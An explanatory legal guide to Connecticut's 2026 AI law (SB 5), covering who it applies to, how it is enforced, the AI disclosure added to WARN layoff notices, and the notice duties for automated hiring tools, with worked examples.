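# Connecticut's AI law (SB 5): which businesses it covers and how they prepared for October 1, 2026

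## What the act regulates and when each part begins

The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, or CART Act, sets rules for several kinds of business that make, sell or use artificial intelligence. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 27, 2026, and its first duties for businesses began on October 1, 2026. It began as Senate Bill 5 (SB 5) and became Public Act 26-15, and lawyers and officials use all of these names. The official text is the Connecticut General Assembly's 74-page *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk, in *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026), called it the most comprehensive state AI law to date.

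Each part of the act has its own trigger, start date and enforcer, and no general test determines who must comply. A business therefore has to check each part separately. For example, a hospital that ranks job applicants with software falls under a different part from a company that sells a paid chatbot.

### From bill to law

SB 5 went to the legislature's General Law Committee on February 4, 2026, and the committee approved it 21–0 on March 16, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). The Senate passed it 32–4 on April 21, and the House passed it 131–17 on May 1.

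The Senate also amended much of the bill on the day it voted. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lists what the amendment removed, including a safe harbor program and rules on labelling synthetic content. The amendment added rules on data embedded in AI-made media, rules on social media and minors, and new limits on how state agencies use AI. Descriptions of the earlier bill are still in circulation and can mislead. For example, LegiScan's summary still lists safe harbor programs and an AI policy office, neither of which is in the signed act.

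Published signing dates also differ. The last page of the act records the governor's approval on May 27, but the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives May 11, the day the bill received its public act number, and a June alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) gives June 2. The difference doesn't affect any business's duties, because the start dates are fixed calendar dates.

### One statute, several laws

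SB 5 covers hiring tools, companion chatbots, the largest AI models, synthetic media, AI subscriptions and social media. Davis Polk said most states would probably have addressed these six subjects in separate bills. The act also includes a short rule on layoff notices.

Of the act's 39 sections, 16 set out duties for private businesses or the related definitions and penalties. The other 23 mostly assign work to state bodies. They create an online AI Academy, for example, and commission a University of Connecticut study of AI's effect on the state's workforce. Most businesses can skip these sections, but two of them could affect businesses. Section 38 restricts the use of AI by state agencies and "any entity acting on behalf of a state agency", so it covers some contractors. Section 18 sets up a working group to propose further AI legislation, including on general-purpose models, and requires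 it to report by February 1, 2027.

The table lists the parts that bind businesses, in order of start date. An "automated employment-related decision technology", or AEDT, is a tool that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that is a substantial factor in an employment decision. A factor is "substantial" if it meaningfully alters the outcome for someone in Connecticut.

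| Part of the act | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | When it begins | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions (§ 1) | Businesses that offer Connecticut residents an AI product under a paid subscription | Signing up, renewing or charging a customer | October 1, 2026 | Attorney General only |
| Largest AI models (§ 2) | Developers that train, or intend to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Employing staff who may report dangers | October 1, 2026; internal reporting channel at large developers by January 1, 2027 | Attorney General |
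| Discrimination claims (§§ 13–14) | Employers | A discrimination complaint involving an AEDT | October 1, 2026 | Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, and the courts |
| AI-made media (§ 15) | Makers of publicly available image, audio or video generators with more than 1 million monthly users | Creating or materially altering media | October 1, 2026 | Attorney General only |
| Layoff notices (§ 26) | Employers that file a federal layoff notice with the state Labor Department | Filing the notice | October 1, 2026 | No enforcer named; the Labor Department receives the disclosure |
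| State agency work (§ 38) | State agencies and entities acting for them | Using AI to deliver public benefits, or in functions that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare | October 1, 2026 | No enforcer named |
| Companion chatbots (§§ 4–6) | Operators of AI companions with users in Connecticut | Providing the companion to a user | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General only |
| Hiring and personnel tools (§§ 7–12) | Employers that use an AEDT in Connecticut, and its developers | Using the AEDT on an applicant or employee | October 1, 2027 | Attorney General only |
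| Social platforms (§ 39) | Platforms that recommend user-generated posts, images or video to people in Connecticut | Showing a personalized feed | January 1, 2028 | Attorney General, and apparently others |

Sections 7 to 12, which cover hiring tools, have an effective date of October 1, 2026, but their requirements, including employer notices, apply to tools that an employer deploys "on or after October 1, 2027". Ropes & Gray made the same distinction in its June timeline between the legal framework, which took effect in 2026, and the main compliance duties, which apply a year later.

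### What counts as artificial intelligence

The act's main definition of artificial intelligence is in section 17, which otherwise deals with the AI Academy. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It is broad enough to include film recommenders and fraud filters as well as chatbots. The parts on subscriptions, companion chatbots and layoff notices use this definition.

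The other parts do not use it. The hiring-tool rules cover "any technology" that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that influences a decision, so an employer cannot avoid them by arguing that its screening software is too simple to be AI. A fixed scoring formula can qualify, and a spreadsheet is excluded only as long as it does not make or materially influence the decision. The media rules cover systems that use machine learning to generate images, audio or video, but not systems that produce only text. The social media rules depend on how a platform chooses what to display, whatever technology it uses.

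### Size thresholds

Most parts of the act apply regardless of a business's headcount or revenue. A ten-person firm that uses software to rank job applicants must follow the same hiring-tool rules as a national retailer, and a start-up with a handful of paying subscribers in Connecticut must give the same notice as a large AI company.

The act contains three numerical tests of who is covered. A "frontier developer" trains, or intends to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the last calendar year, and it must then also run an anonymous reporting channel. The revenue figure includes parent companies and other affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group can meet it. The media rules apply above one million users a month, and the text does not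 limit the count to users in Connecticut.

The layoff rule applies to employers that already have to file notices under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, so it uses that law's size test.

### "Doing business in the state"

The parts on subscriptions, frontier developers and hiring tools apply only to a person "doing business in the state," but none of them defines the phrase. This hardly matters for a company with an office or staff in Connecticut. It is harder to tell whether the phrase covers a software company that sells to Connecticut residents but has no presence in the state.

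In April 2026, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research summarized the subscription rule as covering "in-state providers", the narrowest reading on record. Taken literally, that would exclude most sellers of AI subscriptions, since few are based in Connecticut, and it would be odd to enact a consumer protection rule that missed most of the market. The phrase is also staff shorthand in a summary and does not bind courts.

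The broadest reading, on which a single sale to a resident counts as doing business in Connecticut, would make the subscription rule's doing-business requirement redundant, because the rule already requires that the customer live there. The Connecticut General Assembly could have made the rule depend on customers alone, as it did in the companion, media and social platform parts of the act. Those parts apply based on users or consumers in the state and never mention doing business.

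That points to something in between, such as regular or deliberate selling into the state, though the text leaves unclear how much selling is enough. A company that advertises to Connecticut residents and bills them every month would be unwise to rely on its out-of-state address to avoid the act. A company with only a few incidental customers there has a real argument that the act does not apply to it.

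The hiring part applies to an employer only if it does business in Connecticut and also puts the tool into use there. For frontier developers, doing business in the state is the only connection to Connecticut that the definition requires.

### Enforcement and penalties

Connecticut enforces most of the act through a much older statute, the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), which bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general. The CART Act makes breaking some of its rules an unfair or deceptive practice, so the state has to prove only that a business broke the rule, not that its conduct was unfair.

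CUTPA normally has three kinds of enforcer, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's background note. The Commissioner of Consumer Protection can investigate, order a business to stop and impose civil penalties of up to $5,000. The Attorney General can seek a court injunction. Individuals can also sue, and a court may award them actual and punitive damages and attorney's fees. Courts can also impose civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a willful violation and up to $25,000 for breaching a restraining order.

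The CART Act narrows enforcement considerably. For subscriptions, AI-made media, hiring tools and the general companion rules, it gives enforcement "solely" to the Attorney General, which on its face excludes the commissioner too. It also bars suits under section 42-110g of the general statutes, the CUTPA section that lets private people sue, alone or as a class. A subscriber who never received the required notice can complain to the Attorney General but cannot bring a CUTPA claim over it. Businesses therefore avoid the risk of these class actions, which are often more expensive than state enforcement, and their exposure depends on the Attorney General's priorities.

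Two parts of the act do not expressly exclude private suits under section 42-110g of the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA). The section on companion chatbots and minors gives enforcement solely to the Attorney General. Davis Polk reads the companion rules as a whole as allowing no private suits, and the word "solely" supports that reading, but a plaintiff could cite the missing exclusion to argue otherwise. The social platform section also lacks the word "solely", so both the commissioner and private plaintiffs appear able to use CUTPA there.

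Davis Polk puts the maximum penalty at $5,000 per violation, and the legislature's researchers add that the court penalty is for willful violations. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so the total a business could owe is unclear. The subscription rule forbids entering into or renewing "a subscription with a consumer" without notice, and that wording would let the Attorney General argue that each customer is a separate violation. Under that reading, a business that willfully broke the rule with 1,000 customers could face a maximum penalty of $5 million.

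Only the act's rules on hiring tools include a cure period, which gives a business time to fix a violation before the Attorney General sues. It lasts 60 days, and the Attorney General may choose whether to offer it for violations up to December 31, 2027. Businesses whose duties began in October 2026 have no cure period for those duties.

Three parts of the act fall outside CUTPA. The Attorney General can seek a separate civil penalty from frontier developers in the Hartford court, up to $1,000 per violation, and recover the state's legal costs if it wins. That is a trivial sum for a company able to train a frontier model, and the power to seek an injunction probably matters more. The discrimination provisions amend Connecticut's existing employment discrimination law and use its procedures, so the bar on private CUTPA suits doesn't apply to them. The layoff section specifies no penalty.

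### The privacy law that arrived on the same day

Businesses can easily confuse the CART Act with SB 4, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026), or Public Act 26-64. The governor signed both on May 27. According to Inside Privacy (2026), SB 4's rules on pricing and genetic testing and its changes to the state's privacy act also took effect on October 1, 2026. Data broker registration under SB 4 begins on January 1, 2027. The Connecticut Attorney General publicized the two laws together in *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026).

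SB 4 requires a shop that scans faces at the door to notify its customers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026) explains. SB 4 also limits the use of personal data to set prices and bans the sale of precise location data, and none of these requirements is part of the CART Act.

The two laws are closest on hiring. Proskauer (2026), another law firm, says SB 4 includes rules on employment-related data processing and profiling. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research reported that the version committees had approved by April would let people find out whether a profiling decision that denied them a job had used personal data from a third party, and would let them correct mistakes. An employer that screens applicants with software may therefore have to check both laws, on different timetables.

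The Connecticut Attorney General pointed out in September that the state's privacy act has revenue thresholds and exempts certain industries that other privacy rules already govern. The CART Act has no such general exemption. Its hiring-tool part uses the privacy act's definition of "personal data" but not its limits on who must comply, so a company exempt from the privacy act still has to check whether the CART Act covers it.

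## Employers planning large layoffs

Since October 1, 2026, section 26 of the act has required an employer that serves a federal layoff notice on the Connecticut Labor Department to state as well whether the job cuts are "related to" its use of AI or "another technological change". Separate rules on hiring and personnel tools cover software that helps a manager choose whom to dismiss.

### Which layoffs require a notice

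The federal WARN Act determines which employers have to answer. It requires employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, according to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page. The count excludes people who worked less than six of the past 12 months or who average under 20 hours a week, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. A retailer with 140 staff, 50 of whom work 15-hour weeks, therefore falls below the threshold.

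An employer above the threshold must give notice if, within 30 days, it does any of the following:

- closes a site or an operating unit, so that 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs
- cuts 50 to 499 full-time jobs that make up at least 33% of the workforce at one site
- cuts 500 or more full-time jobs at one site

An employer may owe notice if several smaller rounds of layoffs over 90 days together reach one of these levels, unless it can show that each round had a separate and distinct cause. A company that cuts staff in stages as it rolls out one AI system would struggle to show that.

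These limits exclude many job losses. A 90-person firm that replaces half its staff with software does not have to file anything, and neither does a company that cuts 60 people from a site of 300. The rule also does not cover jobs that an employer stops filling.

### An added answer, with no new notice

Section 26 applies only to an employer that already "serves written notice" under the federal WARN Act, so replacing workers with AI does not itself trigger a notice. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (*Newsweek*, December 3, 2026) could give the opposite impression, because it described Connecticut employers as having to issue WARN notices to evaluate whether job cuts are connected to AI. The law firm Paul Hastings more accurately described the change as extra information in a notice that employers already had to give.

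An employer must disclose "whether" its layoffs are related to technology, so a company that closes a warehouse because its lease has ended still has to say no. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, also interprets the law as requiring an answer with every WARN notice.

Section 26 probably covers plant closings as well as mass layoffs. The duty falls on "each employer" that serves a notice, and the law firms Epstein Becker Green and Ogletree Deakins both include plant closings in their summaries. An employer that shuts a whole site would have a weak argument that it has no layoffs to explain, based on the section's use of the word "layoffs" and the federal law's distinction between mass layoffs and plant closings.

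Federal law requires an employer to give notice of the layoffs to the chief local elected official, the state's Dislocated Worker Unit, and the workers' union or, if they have none, each worker. Section 26 requires the employer to disclose only to the Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to software, so an employer can comply without telling the workers.

### What "related to" means for a claims office

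Suppose an insurer employs 150 full-time people at a claims office in Connecticut. It installs software that does about a third of the work by reading claim forms and settling the simple cases. In the same year, claims fall and the insurer closes the office. It must file a WARN notice because it has more than 100 full-time workers and the closure ends more than 50 jobs, but it is less obvious what the insurer should say about the cause.

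The act does not define "related to", and legal commentators have paraphrased it differently. *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Scace, 2026), a June 1 article for the human resources publisher Brightmine, gives the narrowest version, in which employers disclose whether layoffs "are the result of" AI or another technological change. Two employment law firms read the phrase more broadly. Epstein Becker Green treats layoffs as related if AI was a contributing factor, and Fisher Phillips goes further, counting any connection between the layoffs and the employer's adoption of AI.

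The insurer's answer about the claims office could depend on which reading it follows. Under Scace's wording, it could answer no if the fall in claims would have closed the office even without the software. Under Epstein Becker Green's reading, it should answer yes, provided the software played a real part in the decision. Under Fisher Phillips's reading, it should answer yes even if the software was a minor point in the discussion.

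The act's wording favors the broader readings. The Connecticut General Assembly set a "substantial factor" test for hiring tools but not for layoffs. Scace's phrase also appears in a short summary of the whole law and reads more like shorthand than a considered argument for a stricter test.

But a literal test of any connection would make the answers useless, because staff in many offices now use AI, and an employer could trace some link between that use and almost any job cut. If an office's staff drafted letters with a chatbot, but the office closed because the landlord sold the building, the employer should be able to answer no. "Contributing factor" is the most workable reading, and under it the claims office should answer yes.

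The answer is less clear when the layoffs come before the employer starts using AI. An insurer might close the office because it expects software to do the work next year. Section 26 refers to the employer's "use" of AI, and the insurer has not yet used that software for claims. But the plan to use AI is the reason for the layoffs, and an employer that answered no would be relying on a very small difference between planning to use AI and using it.

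### "Another technological change"

Section 26 uses the act's general definition of artificial intelligence but doesn't define "another technological change". In ordinary English, that phrase covers rule-based software, self-service websites and warehouse robots. The insurer therefore gains nothing by arguing that its claims software is too simple to be AI.

Whose technology counts is less clear. Suppose the office handles claims for other insurers, and demand fell because those customers began processing claims with their own AI. That is not "the employer's use of artificial intelligence", but it may be "another technological change", depending on whether the words "the employer's use of" also apply to that phrase. If they do, only technology that the employer adopts counts; otherwise, a change at a customer or competitor could count too.

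The second reading fits the grammar slightly better, since people don't normally talk about "using" a change. The first is easier to apply, because an employer knows what it has installed but may only be guessing why its customers left. Until the Labor Department or a court settles the point, an employer in this position can avoid choosing by describing the facts in a sentence.

The question also covers both AI and other technology, so an employer could answer yes because of a language model or a new conveyor belt. Connecticut will not be able to count AI-related layoffs from these answers unless the department asks about AI separately.

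### The missing form and the first notices

The act leaves the "form and manner" of the disclosure to the Labor Commissioner. In late November 2026, almost two months after the duty began, the Connecticut Department of Labor had no AI question, form or instructions on its WARN page. The page listed the same contents for a notice as a November 2025 version, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)*: the site, the dates, the number of workers, any union details and a contact person. Employers still had to send a signed letter on company letterhead to the department's Rapid Response Unit. The department may have given instructions to employers that contacted it, but most employers would check the page first.

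The disclosure duty in section 26 starts on a fixed date and does not depend on the commissioner prescribing a form. An employer could still argue that it cannot disclose anything in the prescribed form until one exists. Adding a sentence to the letter takes almost no effort and avoids the problem.

The bicycle maker Cannondale filed one of the first notices after the rule took effect. On October 21 it told the department that it would close its Wilton office, with the first job losses on December 21 and others in phases through the end of 2027. Its letter listed 143 workers who might be affected, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Cannondale is closing Connecticut offices, moving to California* (2026). The company is moving its US sales and operations to California and its global headquarters to the Netherlands. The passages of the letter quoted in the article do not mention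 AI. Cannondale still had to state whether the layoffs were related to AI, though the answer for a relocation like this would normally be no.

The arts and crafts supplier S&S Worldwide also announced 70 job cuts in Colchester that month. It cited business circumstances, the radio station WLAD reported in *Two Connecticut Companies Announce More Than 200 Job Cuts*. That phrase could describe falling sales, new software or both, and section 26 was meant to reduce such vagueness. Neither news report includes an answer to the AI question.

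An employer that doesn't tell the state whether technology played a part in its layoffs faces no fine under section 26. The omission probably doesn't invalidate the federal notice, because the disclosure is a state requirement. A false answer may be riskier in practice than no answer. If an insurer tells investors that AI allowed it to close a claims office but tells the state that technology played no part, a union or a dismissed worker's lawyer could point out the contradiction.

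### New York's year without a yes

New York's labor department began requiring employers to disclose AI-related layoffs in WARN notices in 2025, before Connecticut introduced a similar requirement. Giella reported in December 2026 that no employer had cited AI in a notice in the year since. Giella suggested that AI may not be driving layoffs, or that employers may not be reporting the reason accurately.

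Figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, make the first explanation hard to accept on its own. U.S. employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Meanwhile, total announced cuts from January through October fell 44% from a year earlier, to 617,189 (Blake, 2026, *List of companies laying off employees in December*). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that insurers, makers of consumer products and technology companies were among those citing AI in November.

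These are national figures for announced cuts, so they don't show how many AI-related layoffs in New York were large enough to require a notice. Companies may also exaggerate the role of AI, since investors may prefer to hear about automation rather than weak sales. Both points make a low count in New York plausible, but they do much less to explain a count of zero in a large state when employers nationally attribute a fifth of announced cuts to AI. Inaccurate or reluctant reporting is the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

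Confusion may also have contributed. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told *Newsweek* that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut's statute makes the answer mandatory by saying that employers "shall disclose", but there is no official guidance yet on what counts.

### California's stricter test

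California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect in July 2027. It uses a different test from Connecticut's, requiring additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology has "caused" a mass layoff, relocation or termination, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. If the claims office were in California, the insurer would have a better argument for not making those disclosures, because it could attribute the closure to falling demand. Under Connecticut's wording, the software's role would still count even if demand had also fallen.

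California's SB 951 requires employers to give their disclosures to the affected workers, and it requires the state's Employment Development Department to publish a quarterly summary of job losses due to technology. The bill amends California's own layoff-notice law without changing that law's size thresholds, 60-day notice period or penalties. Connecticut instead added its question to a federal layoff notice and does not require its Labor Department to publish the answers.

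Connecticut may later ask employers for more information about layoffs. Section 29 of the act requires a University of Connecticut institute to assess ways of tracking AI-related layoffs and recommend what further data the Labor Department should collect. Its report is due on January 1, 2027. US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed a bill that would require companies and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor for a public report.

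### What to record before filing

Nixon Peabody's *Connecticut's new AI legislation* (2026) described the disclosure rule on May 18, nine days before the governor signed the act. After the signing, Ogletree Deakins advised employers to evaluate whether job cuts might be related to AI or other technological advances and to consider how to communicate this, but it did not list the records they should keep.

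For the claims office, the useful records would show when the software went live, what share of claims it handled, and the number of claims before and after. The document in which managers approved the closure matters most, because it shows what they believed at the time. If it lists savings from the software as a reason to close, the insurer will find it hard to defend answering no.

The insurer could then write that software had taken over part of the office's work and that claims had also fallen. That would answer the question without attributing all 150 job losses to AI. The insurer has to settle the wording before it serves the notice, normally at least 60 days before the first job ends. The human resources staff who draft the notice may need to ask the managers who chose to close the office how the software affected their decision.

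## Employers and vendors using automated hiring and personnel tools

Sections 7 to 12 of the act cover software that helps an employer decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. Employers must tell applicants and workers about the software, and vendors must give employers the information they need to do so. The act does not ban any tool. Lawyers Brianna Dally and David Stauss pointed out on LexBlog soon after the signing that it also gives nobody a right to opt out or appeal. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* highlights that, unlike New York City's law, the act does not require a bias audit before an employer uses a tool.

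The duties apply only to tools deployed on or after October 1, 2027, so an employer that used software to rank applicants in autumn 2026 did not have to disclose this to them under this part of the act.

### The coverage test

A tool counts as an automated employment-related decision technology (AEDT) only if it meets every part of the definition in section 7. It must process personal data, which broadly means information that can be linked to an identifiable person. Résumés, test answers and attendance records are personal data, but the sales totals a shop might use to forecast how many cashiers it needs in December are not.

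The tool must also use computation to generate an output. The act lists predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores and "other information", so almost any result qualifies. In *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*, a May 2026 alert from the law firm Littler, King and Ray thought the definition was aimed at predictive tools but would probably also cover generative AI that could cause discriminatory harm. The definition does not require harm. If a manager pastes 30 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, asks for the best five and interviews those five, the chatbot's answer is an output that shaped a hiring decision.

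The output must then be a "substantial factor" in the decision. Proskauer noted in June 2026 that the act does not explain when a factor "meaningfully alters the outcome", so most disputes are likely to arise over this requirement. The committee version that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) published in April offers some guidance. It covered any factor that helped in making a decision and was "capable of altering" it. The final wording requires an actual effect, so an employer could argue that the score did not alter the outcome if a recruiter read every résumé and only glanced at the score.

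The difficulty with that argument is that the employer owes the notice before the decision, when nobody yet knows whether the score will change the result. The employer therefore has to judge from how its staff normally use the tool. If recruiters usually interview the people at the top of the list, the list alters outcomes. Paying for ranking software also makes it harder for an employer to claim that the software makes no difference.

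The decision must be "employment-related", which includes hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal, renewal of employment, selection for training or an apprenticeship, and decisions about the terms or conditions of a job. Mintz's *Connecticut is the Latest State to Pass AI Legislation Impacting Employers* (June 2026) contrasts this with New York City's law, which is limited to hiring, promotion and screening. The committee version also included decisions to "recruit" and named software that aims job advertisements at chosen groups. The final act contains neither, so it probably does not cover a tool that only decides who sees an advertisement.

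The act excludes nonmaterial changes to a person's tasks, hours or assignments, and decisions about workplace health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring.

The definition also excludes word processors, spreadsheets, databases and similar software, as long as they do not make or materially influence an employment decision. It excludes systems whose use is incidental to the decision, and purely descriptive, diagnostic or statistical information that nobody relies on to make it. These exclusions mostly restate the substantial-factor test in negative terms.

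### Applying the test to four tools

A **résumé ranker** is the clearest example of a covered tool. It processes personal data to produce a score that recruiters use to choose whom to interview. The final act dropped the committee version's explicit mention of résumé screening, but it still covers this tool because the definition includes rankings and scores.

Whether an **interview chatbot** is an AEDT depends on what it does with the answers. A chatbot that scores applicants' replies is an AEDT. A chatbot that asks a single question, such as whether the applicant has a driver's license, and rejects everyone who answers no is also an AEDT, because a "constraint" counts as a factor under the act. A chatbot that only offers interview times and gives directions to the office is not an AEDT, because it has no effect on who gets the job.

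Several lawyers have described the chatbot rule more broadly. *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (Schwartz, 2026), a May article by a partner at Shipman & Goodwin, includes automated schedulers that seem human among the systems that need a disclosure. According to the LexBlog article, an employer must disclose the interaction whether or not the tool is a substantial factor in a decision. Section 9, which contains the disclosure rule, does not repeat the substantial-factor test, but it applies only to AEDTs, and a tool must meet that test to be an AEDT.

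Lawyers disagree most about shift-scheduling software. Schwartz, Fisher Phillips, and ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* all include it among the tools the act could cover. Ogletree Deakins emphasized that the act excludes scheduling decisions, which is closer to the text, since assigning a cashier to Tuesday instead of Wednesday is a scheduling decision.

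The exclusion depends on the decision, though, so a tool that is exempt for one use can be covered for another. K&L Gates' *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) gives the example of scheduling or productivity tools that employers use for discipline or termination. Suppose a scheduling tool also counts late arrivals and gives each worker a reliability score. If a manager dismisses the workers with the lowest scores, the employer must have notified them before making the decision.

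It is unclear whether the act covers large cuts in hours, such as when a scheduler reduces someone from 38 hours a week to 12 for several months. The act excludes "nonmaterial" changes in hours, which implies that material ones count, but it also excludes scheduling decisions without any such limit. If every change in hours were scheduling, the word "nonmaterial" would be unnecessary. The more sensible reading is that setting weekly shifts is scheduling, while a lasting cut from full-time to part-time changes the terms of employment.

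A spreadsheet of test scores is outside the act if a manager types in 12 applicants' results and reads them, because the spreadsheet only stores the scores the manager relies on. If someone adds a formula that weights a typing test at 60% and an interview at 40%, then hides everyone below 70, the spreadsheet is no longer outside the act because it determines whom the manager considers.

Sorting is a borderline case. It is a computation that produces a ranking, but with 12 names, the manager could learn as much from a quick look. If there are 900 names and the manager stops reading at row 50, the sort determines which applicants the manager sees. The committee version would have excluded a spreadsheet unless it actually made the decision. Under the final wording, a spreadsheet loses the exclusion if it materially influences the decision, so the legislature narrowed this exclusion even as it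 tightened the definition of "substantial factor".

An employer should also check where the scores came from. If an online testing service marked the answers automatically, its software may be an AEDT even if the spreadsheet is not.

### Telling people they are interacting with a tool

Section 9 applies to AEDTs that are "intended to interact" with an applicant or employee. The employer must make sure each person who interacts with such a tool is told so in plain language. An interview chatbot needs this disclosure, but a résumé ranker probably does not, because applicants upload a file and never deal with the ranker directly.

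No disclosure is necessary if a reasonable person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AEDT. The exception applies to obvious decision technology, not to obvious automation in general, and an applicant may see that a chat window is automated without realizing that it is scoring the answers. An employer can avoid a dispute over the exception by opening the chat with a sentence such as "This is an automated tool, and its score will help us decide whom to interview."

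### The written notice before a decision

Section 10 requires a fuller, written notice when an employer deploys an AEDT to generate an output for making an employment decision, or as a substantial factor in making one. The employer must give it to the applicant or employee before the decision, and it must contain six things:

1. the fact that the employer has deployed an AEDT
2. the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision
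3. the tool's trade name
4. the kinds of personal data that the tool will use, and how that data will count toward the decision
5. the sources of that data
6. contact information for the employer

Suppose an invented manufacturer, Harbor Tool Company, uses an invented résumé ranker called RankWell to fill a machinist's job in New Haven. Its notice could read:

> Harbor Tool Company uses an automated employment-related decision technology called RankWell to help decide whom to interview for this machinist position. RankWell compares your work history, education, licenses and skills with the requirements in the job advertisement and gives you a score from 0 to 100. Required licenses and recent machining experience count most. Our recruiter sees applications in order of score and usually reads the top 40. RankWell collects information about you only from your résumé and application form. RankWell's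 maker treats the exact weight of each item as a trade secret, and we are withholding the weights because Connecticut law does not require us to disclose trade secrets. Harbor Tool's human resources office can answer questions at 203-555-0142.

The notice includes the sentence about the recruiter because it must explain how the data will be assessed "in reaching a decision". A description of the scoring alone would not explain what happens to someone ranked 41st. The paragraph on sources would need to change if RankWell also used data from a professional networking site or bought data from a broker. An employer with no trade secrets can omit the fourth paragraph.

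The act sets no minimum interval between the notice and the decision. If RankWell rejects low scorers automatically, the decision may come seconds after an applicant presses "submit", so the notice has to appear before the applicant does so. Placing it on the application form is safer than posting it on a general careers page, because the employer must "provide" the notice to the applicant, who may never visit the careers page.

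Some published advice lists duties that never became law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), dated May 7, says employers must explain adverse decisions and tell people about their rights to examine and correct data. K&L Gates also said on May 15 that employers must explain adverse decisions, as did Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, a Holland & Knight alert published on June 2, after the governor had signed the act. All three describe the committee version of the bill. The final act does not require employers to explain a rejection.

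DLA Piper's later summary, *Connecticut* (Djuric, 2026), lists the notice's contents correctly. But the summary, published on August 3, links to the firm's May alert for details of other provisions, so a reader could still rely on the old list. An employer that followed that list would do more than the act requires in one respect and less in another, because the committee version's main notice did not include the data categories or their sources.

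### What the vendor must provide

Section 8 requires the developer of an AEDT to give the employer "all information" it needs for the disclosure and the written notice. Mintz, ArentFox Schiff and Littler's King and Ray all noted that the act does not list this information. King and Ray also asked whether a vendor must create information it does not already have.

The six items in the notice supply much of the missing list. A vendor knows its product's trade name and should know what data the product reads and where it gets it. Explaining how the tool assesses the data is harder. The maker of a ranker trained on past hiring decisions may not be able to say why one résumé scored 81 and another 78. But the employer writes its notice before anyone has a score, so it needs only a general account of the method. A vendor that cannot provide one would leave its customers unable to comply.

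The duty applies only if the tool was advertised, marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed to materially influence employment decisions. The committee version had no such limit. According to the LexBlog article, the limit matters most to vendors of multipurpose products. The maker of a general chatbot normally has no duty when a manager decides on their own to rank résumés with it. The manager's employer still has to write the notice and work out for itself how the chatbot assesses the data, which is a practical reason to keep managers from using general chatbots for hiring.

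An employer that builds its own ranking tool is both the developer and the deployer. It has no vendor to ask for documentation, so the people who built the tool have to write it.

The vendor's duty in Section 8 took effect on October 1, 2026, but it applies to technology "deployed in the state on or after October 1, 2027". A vendor that gave its customers no information in October 2026 therefore broke no rule, although King and Ray and ArentFox Schiff both date the duty from October 1, 2026. Employers will still want the information well before October 2027, since they cannot draft an accurate notice without it.

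### Trade secrets

Vendors and employers do not have to disclose trade secrets or other information that state or federal law protects. Anyone who withholds information on this ground must notify the person who would otherwise have received it and explain why. Schwartz says the notice must also identify what is being withheld. Section 11 does not require this, although a notice that gave no indication of what was withheld would be hard to understand.

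The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes this as a notice to the employee or applicant. The bill's own wording is broader, so if RankWell's maker withheld its scoring weights, it would have to send a notice to Harbor Tool. Harbor Tool would then tell applicants that it was withholding the same information.

The exception covers only the protected information, not the rest of the notice. RankWell's maker might have a good claim to secrecy over its exact weights, but it would have a weak claim over the fact that the product reads work histories and no claim over the trade name it advertises. It is less certain how much a vendor can withhold about its method. If a vendor called the whole method secret, the most informative part of the notice would be almost empty.

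### Contracts that move the employer's duties to the vendor

A vendor may agree to take over the employer's duties under sections 9 and 10. For example, it could show the notice on the application page it already runs for the employer. The contract must be binding and state clearly which duties the vendor has assumed. A general promise to "comply with applicable law" would probably not be clear enough.

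Such a contract may also reduce the information the vendor has to give the employer. Section 8 makes that duty subject to the provision on contracts, and an employer that no longer writes the notice needs less information. The vendor will in turn need information from the employer, because it cannot describe how Harbor Tool's recruiter uses the scores unless Harbor Tool explains it.

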